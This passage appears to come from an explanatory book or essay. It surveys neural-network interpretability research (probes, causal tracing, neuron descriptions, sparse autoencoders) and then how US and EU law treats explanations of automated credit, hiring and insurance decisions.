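Information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also use *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. For example, a probe might learn to tell from a language network's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. People often then assume that the network uses this information.

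Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that assumption with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on data in which a property, such as tense or whether the subject is singular, could not help with the task, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. Probes could recover the property about equally well from both kinds of network. The result also held when the researchers trained the networks' word representations from scratch instead of starting with ready-made ones, which already carry such information.

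They also invented a task they fully controlled. The networks processed strings of letters, and the correct answer depended on whether exactly one of two conditions was true. The researchers then added the letter "c" to some strings. In one dataset it appeared at random, in a second it correlated with another property of the strings but not with the answer, and in two more it predicted the answer partly or fully. Probes could detect the letter much more often than chance even when it appeared at random.

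Every letter that enters a network changes some activations, and training is unlikely to remove that trace unless it hurts performance. A probe can then learn to detect a trace that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by erasing it and seeing what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The method trains a probe, removes whatever the probe used, and repeats this until new probes of the same kind can no longer read the property. For example, if the activations were two numbers and the probe read a word's part of speech from the first, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The researchers then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts the word. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended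 on it.

Erasing almost any information does some harm, so Elazar and colleagues compared the damage with that from removing an equal amount of randomly chosen information. Even with this comparison, the intervention is imprecise. Part of speech is correlated with other properties, such as a word's position in the sentence, so erasing it may partly erase them too. And because the probes are simple, a property may survive in a form that they can't detect but later layers can use.

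### Finding a fact and editing it

Language models contain many facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and researchers have tried to find where each one is stored. In *causal tracing*, they garble the words "Eiffel Tower" inside the model so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activity in one place at a time and measure how much each restoration recovers the answer. If restoring a middle layer works best, they may conclude that the fact is stored there.

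A common way to check such a conclusion is to edit the layer and see whether the answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be in that layer, that no other layer would have worked better, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. An edit can change the answer even if the answer doesn't come from the edited layer.

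Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. When they replaced one fact with another, tracing did not help identify which layer to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one of these, tracing results were related to success, but which layer they edited predicted success far better.

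Causal tracing is an intervention, and it can accurately show that restoring a certain layer's activity restores the model's answer. "The fact is stored in this layer" is a story about that result. Researchers found the story plausible enough to use it to choose where to edit, but finding out where edits work best required trying them in other places.

### Testing written descriptions of neurons

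In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A description such as "mentions of years" makes it easy to imagine what the neuron is for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turned such descriptions into two testable claims.

The first claim is that the neuron is active for all texts that refer to the concept and for no others. A neuron for years should be active for "1987" and "the year after the war", but not for "1,987 sheep". Testing this claim requires only observation, and it catches descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. The second claim is that the neuron carries the concept to the rest of the model. To test this, researchers change the neuron's activation and see whether the model treats the text as though it referred to a different year. A neuron could pass the first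 test and fail the second, like neuron A in the first invented network.

Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates in the first test and little or no causal effect in the second. Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is precise enough for such descriptions and whether single neurons are the right thing to describe. A description can also depend on the choice of examples. In earlier work, researchers who looked at the same neurons with different collections of text came up with different explanations.

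### Hypotheses that could turn out to be wrong

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on the insides of networks relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their main examples is class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond more to some classes than to others. A neuron that responds only to dogs looks important, but researchers studied such neurons for years before anyone systematically compared the effects of silencing them with the effects of silencing neurons whose responses are hard to interpret.

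Two claims about a neuron in an image network illustrate the difference. "This neuron is involved in recognising dogs" is consistent with almost any result, whether the effect is small, large or limited to a few breeds. "Silencing this neuron will reduce accuracy on dogs by at least 20 percentage points, and on other animals by less than two" will probably turn out false unless the network depends on the neuron to recognise dogs, so it is a real test, like the manager's prediction about Firefox in the libraries.

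Methods have improved since 2020. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that research based on interventions comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it says that using an explanation to fix a model also requires a part of the network whose role stays the same, interventions with predictable effects, and a clear statement in advance of what would count as failure. Current methods often can't provide all of these. In the editing results, for example, knowing where tracing had its largest effect did not let researchers predict where an edit would work.

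### Networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's connections are set to random numbers. Such a network can't recognise dogs or predict text, so any story about what its parts are for must be false. If a method's explanations are as convincing for a random network as for a trained one, they can't be evidence of what the trained network has learned.

Heap and colleagues made this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks up the first network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope these features will be easier to understand than neurons. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models with random connections, then had an automated system describe the features and score the descriptions.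 The features of the random models were about as easy to interpret as those of the trained ones.

The likely reason is that the text itself has regular patterns. The word "Paris" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, so some combination of neurons will respond to it consistently, and "mentions of Paris" will accurately describe when that combination is active. A trained model may still use its "Paris" feature to answer questions about France, but a good score for the description is no evidence that it does.

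*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to pictures of people. It warns that feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Causal analyses can do this because silencing a neuron usually changes the output even in a random network, since the neuron is connected to the output. Silencing a neuron therefore supports the story that it detects dogs only if the damage is mainly to the network's handling of dogs and is larger than the damage from silencing a neuron at random.

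### Are most neurons understandable after all?

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, helped to propose this explanation but rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

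Cammarata now says the famous neuron detects V shapes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that he opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what single thing they might share, and found the answer obvious. The students who explained the firefighters' success probably had a similar feeling, so the fact that the answer felt obvious is weak evidence. The neuron's responses to other pictures are better evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A theory that the neuron simply responds to a mix of cats and cars would not have predicted this.

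For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts these two sides separately. He estimates that about 90% of the sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but as Mowshowitz points out, this figure is not comparable with those for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The two GPT-2 XL figures are for the same model, but they still rely on different tools and standards.

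With 500 neurons, sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He sees these as extensions of a single job. In his account, another neuron tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. The more elaborate a description can be, the easier it is to find one that covers a mixed set of examples. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

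Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and warns against relying too heavily on any single score. His audit mainly measures *legibility*, meaning whether people can understand what makes a neuron active. A high percentage helps researchers form hypotheses, but it doesn't show what the model does with these neurons. Ravichander and colleagues' networks, for example, contained legible information about tense that their task didn't require.

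### What the neurons do to the output

In Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using both observation and intervention. They silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe. This partly answers the worry that a simple description leaves out a neuron's weak activity, though a small average increase in loss could hide large effects on rare tasks.

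AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test of legibility. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the 5% error rate applies to both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

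In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activity with activity that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description had to be right about the activity that affects the output, so the result bears on causal role as well as legibility. But the result applies to the neuron's strong activations, and a description can predict when a neuron is active without explaining how later layers respond.

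In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, study how individual neurons affect a model's output. In the models they study, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running calculation. Shone and Dunlap translate this list into the words it makes more or less likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Passwords and the Bible seem unrelated to someone who looks only at the inputs. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so a reader who trusted it would miss what the neuron does.

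Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's, which is a percentage of neurons. Reading words from a neuron's output is still a form of interpretation, but Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by silencing neurons and by moving their outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. Their work is therefore relevant to both legibility and causal role. Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is also relevant to both. It finds that neurons are as good as sparse autoencoders for tracing compact chains of cause and effect through a model.

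Shone and Dunlap's results on facts also show backups. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. An auditor who silenced any one of them might see no change and wrongly conclude that it played no part. Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, they can't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

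In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for their apparent meaning. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This shows only that their activity correlates with harmful text. Adding the neurons' outputs to the model's calculation also steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which shows that the neurons can affect what the model writes. But as with Hase and colleagues' edits, this doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

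Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models do worse on questions about the subject. Information that a model contains but doesn't currently use can still matter, because a change to the model or its instructions might bring it back into use.

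## Whether law should require a sensible reason or the true one

A person refused a loan by a bank can't silence neurons in the bank's model, or even change one entry in her application and run the model again. She depends on the reasons the law makes the bank give her. The law could require the true reason, an accurate statement of which inputs the model relied on in her case. It could instead require a sensible reason, a plausible story about why those inputs should predict repayment. The choice matters because a bank may be able to give one without the other.

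### The age of an applicant's car

US credit law requires the true reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, applicants whom a lender turns down have a right to know the main reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored" by the lender. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

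Under this rule, a lender must give the reason it actually used, even if that reason is strange, and can't substitute a more sensible one. This also applies to decisions by people. If an application passes a computer's scoring system and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons the lender gives must come from the officer's review, even if the system had considered the same facts.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she had lived there too briefly. Most people could guess that, but the age of a car is harder to interpret, because an old car might suggest that she is short of money and a new one that she already has a large car loan. Congress seems to have had more helpful notices in mind. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under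 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, where the examples include a "short residence in the area" and a "recent change of employment".

Lenders also have some choice over which factors to call the main reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods and any other that gives similar results. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for everyone who applied. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 points:

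| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Age of car | 25 | 30 | 48 |
| Time in present job | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | 130 |

The applicant lost the most points on length of residence (15) when compared with people who barely passed, but on the age of her car (23) when compared with all applicants. The lender could truthfully put either at the top of the notice. When a score is a sum of points, these shortfalls are the factors' Shapley values with the signs reversed, and the two methods differ only in the baseline. So even a rule that demands the true reason lets a lender choose whichever reason sounds better.

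The more complex a model is, the more easily a sensible reason for its decision can differ from the true one. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) warned lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A footnote added that many explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of their bail model show that the warning was sound.

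The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. Regulation B and its commentary stayed in force and still included the example of the car in August 2026.

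A larger change came in April 2026 with a CFPB rule, in effect since July 21, that narrows lenders' liability under Regulation B. Previously, the regulation recognised that a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that hurt a protected group, even without meaning to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule removes this kind of liability from Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) notes that the rule does not change the notice requirements. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and some other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, still allow such claims.

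If the new rule survives, Regulation B will still require a lender to disclose that it took the age of an applicant's car into account. But it won't require the lender to justify that choice unless the lender is deliberately using the car's age as a proxy for something like race.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), also asked for the true reason in a February 2025 judgment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough, although her credit score was good.

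The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and the court that had to enforce this ruling asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the judges suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

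That suggestion amounts to reporting an intervention, and it fits the facts of the case. A general account of credit scoring, in which people who pay their bills get good scores and people with good scores get contracts, would sound sensible, but it would imply that the company should have accepted this customer. Only an account of what happened to her own data could explain the refusal.

Such an explanation can still mislead if it covers only one change at a time, because changing any one fact may make no difference even when several facts together decide the result. The customer also cannot check what the company tells her. The judgment partly addresses this. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which can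 examine it in private.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law that would have weakened the GDPR's article on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a compromise draft among the member states dropped the change to that article. The proposal was still in the legislative process in spring 2026.

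### Regulators who ask whether the results make sense

For 15 years, US bank supervisors left more room for sensible reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks how to avoid losing money through wrong or misused models, and listed "sound design, theory, and logic" as part of good model development. The full guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also publishes, called on banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened. Banks could also ask experts to "check the intuition behind the outcomes" and judge whether the results were sensible.

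The intuition check was optional, and the same guidance recommended much stronger tests. Banks were to change a model's inputs slightly, where appropriate, and see whether the outputs stayed within an expected range. They could also change several inputs together to look for interactions that were "not intuitively clear". The supervisors also warned that staff who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An expert checking whether results make sense may also be less likely to challenge them if her department profits from them.

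On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* no longer mentions intuition, though it still recommends reviewing the "reasonableness and appropriateness" of results. It says that examining a model's theory may be important for some models, but that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, and it sets no enforceable standards. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 guide to credit-scoring models and promises a request for information about banks' use of AI.

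Insurance regulators have come closer to requiring a plausible story. In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the chief insurance regulators of the US states, adopted a white paper called *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It advises state regulators to ask insurers how each variable used to set prices relates to the risk of a loss. The answer should go beyond correlation but need not prove causation. If the insurer has no "rational explanation", the regulator may want to examine the variable more closely. The white paper isn't binding, so what an insurer must do depends on each state's law.

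A regulator can reasonably treat a missing explanation as a reason to look harder. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, failing to find a story was more informative than finding one, provided that most of the links a model uses seem sensible to people. The danger is that the regulator stops looking when an insurer has a good explanation. An insurer could explain every variable on its list very well without showing which of them make much difference to the price.

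### Musical taste and the case for an intelligible link

Several legal scholars think the law should demand more than accuracy, at least when a model harms a protected group. Kim starts from US employment law, which lets an employer defend a test that disadvantages such a group by showing that it is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Courts developed this defence for tests meant to measure a particular ability, so they could ask whether the test measured that ability and whether the job required it. A data-mined model uses whatever correlates with good performance rather than measuring a chosen ability. If "job related" only means "correlated with performance on the job", the model passes by definition. Kim therefore wants courts to ask what the correlation means and whether it reflects a cause.

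Her point is strongest for correlations in the data that the employer used to build the model, because the program selected the inputs for those correlations. Predicting how well new employees will perform is a real test, since a model can fail it. But passing it would not remove the deeper worry, as an example about musical taste shows.

Suppose a hiring model favours people who like a certain kind of music, because employees with that taste get better ratings from their supervisors. The company has 500 employees from each of two ethnic groups. In the first group, 80% like the music and 60% get a good rating. In the second, 20% like the music and 40% get a good rating, because the supervisors are prejudiced. Within each group, taste has nothing to do with ratings. Overall, 56% of the people who like the music get a good rating, compared with 44% of the others. This association will hold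 for new employees as long as the supervisors stay prejudiced. A court that accepted correlation as a defence would have to accept this model, although musical taste predicts ratings only because it is a proxy for ethnicity.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) propose a rule for such cases in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, written as the judgment of a fictional court. If a model disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that its scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. An employer that doesn't understand why its model works can't rule out that the model works by detecting the protected trait, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

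The rule puts the burden on the party with the data, which seems right, but much depends on what counts as explaining performance. If the employer only needs a plausible story, it could argue that the music is complex and appeals to patient people, and that patience helps in the job. A comparison within each ethnic group would be much more revealing. It would show, without any theory about the music, that people who like it get no better ratings than colleagues of the same ethnicity who don't.

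In *"Plausible Cause"*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) gives a different reason for wanting explanations. The US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for a search, and officers traditionally had to explain why the facts they observed suggested a crime. This also helped to ensure that they searched roughly the right people. A machine may now be able to pick out suspects accurately without an explanation. Brennan-Marquez argues that explanations would still matter, because judges use them to hold officials to account and to weigh values other than accuracy.

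A judge may have good reason to forbid an accurate search that nobody can explain, even if plausible stories are poor evidence of how a model works. But the judge can use an explanation to hold an officer to account only if it describes the real grounds for the search. If a machine flagged a house because of its electricity use, but the officer gives a sensible account of suspicious visitors, the judge will be weighing the wrong facts.

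### When intuition is the test

Selbst and Barocas think the debate confuses two problems. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but not why they should work. Regulation B, the GDPR and most technical methods of explanation deal with inscrutability. A lender that discloses "age of automobile" has described its rule, but an applicant who wants to know whether the rule is fair or sound still has to judge by whether it seems reasonable to her.

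Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can identify obviously good and obviously bad rules. Doctors used it to catch the asthma rule. But they object that requiring an intelligible link makes intuition the legal test, and intuition leads to mistakes in both directions. People accept false links that have a good story, as the students did when they explained invented facts about firefighters, and reject valid links that seem strange.

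A legal test of this kind would also be easy to pass. Employers can hire experts to explain almost any correlation, and language models now write convincing explanations at almost no cost. The test would therefore stop few bad models, and it might stop some good ones whose builders admit that they don't know why an input works.

Kim, and Grimmelmann and Westreich, could reply that they want evidence of a cause and not just a story about one. That test would be much harder to pass dishonestly, but honest employers could struggle with it too. The call-centre employers in the browser study, for example, would have had to run an experiment or measure initiative separately before using a fact that their software had recorded automatically. Whether the extra work is justified depends on how much harm the model does, and Kim's proposal applies only where a protected group is worse off.

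*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, draws on the work of Creel and Hellman to distinguish between governments and private companies in considering who should have to give good reasons. US governments often need a rational basis for their decisions, partly because people can't take their case to a rival government. Private companies have no such general duty and are often free to decide for poor reasons. The textbook argues that companies still owe people some justification when the stakes are high, and that being able to try another lender only slightly weakens this duty.

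### Blue shoes and fast runners

The textbook tests the demand for causal links with the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. In one version, the faster runners in this year's group happen to prefer blue shoes and the slower ones prefer red. A coach who relies on this coincidence will do no better than chance with next year's runners. Testing the rule on enough new runners would show that it doesn't work, without anyone having to think about what causes speed.

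In another version, every runner buys the same model of shoe from the same supplier. Sizes below 8 are red, and sizes 8 and up are blue. Runners with bigger feet are faster, with a big jump in speed just above size 7. Shoe colour therefore reliably predicts a runner's speed year after year, although it has no effect on it. A rule that allowed only causes of the outcome as inputs would forbid the coach from using shoe colour to predict speed.

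Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan still see a problem, because the coach may not know that these conditions hold. If a second supplier starts selling blue shoes in size 6, the colour will stop being a good guide. She can't discover this by testing on runners from previous years, because they all bought from the old supplier.

The example separates two demands that are easy to confuse. One is that the input must cause the outcome, and the shoes fail it. The other is that somebody must know why the input and the outcome go together. The coach can meet it by finding out about the supplier, which also tells her what to watch for. She would also see that she could measure the runners' feet, or simply time them. Kim's question about what a correlation means is reasonable if this kind of explanation is enough to answer it, but too strict if the input has to be a cause.

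A plausible story wouldn't give the coach this knowledge. The runners don't choose their colour, but she might assume they do and decide that those who choose blue are calm and pace themselves well, much as Housman thought that people who install Firefox make active choices. She would then pay attention to the runners' characters when she ought to be watching the shoe shop.

### What people do with the stories they ask for

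For *The Art of Deciding with Data* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat interviewed hiring professionals who check applicants' credit reports. These reports list debts and missed payments but don't explain them, and they are little direct evidence of how somebody will do a job. Kiviat found that the professionals tried to work out the story behind the figures, sometimes by asking the applicant. Many of them saw debts from an illness or a lost job as forgivable, but saw debts from careless spending as a sign of bad character.

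Looking for the story behind a credit report can help applicants, since a missed payment during cancer treatment is probably a poor guide to honesty. But it also lets employers' moral views affect the decision. Two applicants with identical reports could get different results because one told a better story, or because one met an interviewer who had once been in debt. Kiviat's evidence comes from what people told her about their decisions, so it can't show whether the stories led them to choose better employees.

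*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines the political fight over car insurers' use of credit information to set prices. The insurers' main defence was that credit information predicts claims. Many policymakers wanted to know why it does, and the answer affected whether they thought the practice was fair. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers, in which case higher prices for people with bad credit might seem deserved. But people short of money may also be more likely to claim for a small dent that others would pay to repair themselves. If their money trouble began with the death of a spouse, charging them more seems cruel.

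Many states responded by limiting how far insurers can count "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, child or parent. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain, these laws reflect a belief that people should not suffer for things they couldn't control. To apply this principle, a regulator needs some idea of what causes the outcome, which an accurate list of the model's inputs doesn't provide.

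The people who demanded an explanation often already knew that the model used credit information. They wanted to decide whether it should, rather than find out what it relied on. That is a good reason to ask about causes, but it makes a false story more harmful. If policymakers wrongly believe that bad credit reflects careless driving, they will think that widows with bad credit deserve to pay more.

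### Predictors of share prices, with and without a theory

Another defence of sensible reasons is that associations backed by a good theory should last longer. The 2011 bank guidance relied on a similar idea when it called for the judgment behind a model's design to be consistent with published research. Finance is a convenient place to test whether such associations last longer, because researchers have published hundreds of facts about companies that seemed to predict which shares would do well, and anyone can check how these predictors did afterwards.

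*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published predictors with ones that a computer found by searching 29,000 accounting ratios, such as one item in a company's accounts divided by another. The search kept every ratio whose association with later returns was more than twice its standard error, without requiring an explanation of why the ratio should matter. Even if none of the 29,000 ratios had any real connection with returns, about 1,300 would have passed by luck, so one might expect the data-mined predictors to do much worse than the published ones in later years.

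The associations found by the computer search predicted about as well as those found by researchers. Both kinds kept roughly half of their predictive power after the period in which they were found. The search also rediscovered many of the themes in the published research, such as how much companies invest and how many new shares they issue.

Some published predictors come with the explanation that the shares are riskier, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. These predictors later did worse than the data-mined ones, even though a return for risk should last, because the risk is still there after everyone has read the paper. Published predictors with more rigorous mathematical models behind them also tended to do worse. Only 18% of the published predictors had a risk explanation, so the finding about risk comes from a fairly small group.

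These findings count against the idea that a respectable theory makes an association more reliable, but they may not apply everywhere. Investors trade on patterns they know about, which tends to destroy those patterns, whereas publishing a pattern in patients' biology doesn't change it. Accountants also designed the figures behind the data-mined ratios to describe a company's health, so a good deal of human judgment had gone into the data before the search began. A search through irrelevant data, such as the colours of companies' logos, would probably have done worse. Finally, the study measured how long associations last, which doesn't show whether a particular model uses them.

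### Recording how a model was built

If intuition can't settle whether a strange rule is justified, Selbst and Barocas propose that regulators examine the process that produced the model. The model's builders would record the choices they made, the options they rejected, and the constraints they worked under. A company that showed it had built its model with care could then sometimes justify a rule that nobody can explain.

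Evolv reportedly left commuting distance out of its hiring algorithm because of the risk of racial discrimination. An explanation of the finished model would not mention that decision, because distance was not in the model. A record of the decision would show a regulator that the company had noticed the problem, and might also show how much accuracy it had given up. If a company had kept distance in its model, its record would show whether anyone had looked for a less harmful alternative.

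Records also have weaknesses. Builders can write down only what they know, and D'Amour and colleagues' kidney models relied on different things even though only the random seed had changed. An honest account of how the team chose its data and type of network would have been the same for all of them. A company that expects a regulator to read its files also has a reason to fill them with sensible explanations. The most useful records would therefore include the results of interventions and what the builders predicted before running them.

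Banks are already familiar with documenting models. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its main assumptions are. The 2026 version says only that adequate documentation helps, and a bank that ignores the guidance won't face criticism for that alone.

The notice would tell the applicant with the car that its age counted against her, and the lender would also keep a record. From that record, a regulator could see how many decisions change when only the car's age changes, whether the link with repayment holds among people with similar incomes, and whether a model without the car would have been almost as accurate. Even if the lender had no idea why a car's age predicts repayment, the regulator could decide whether to allow its use without asking for a story.
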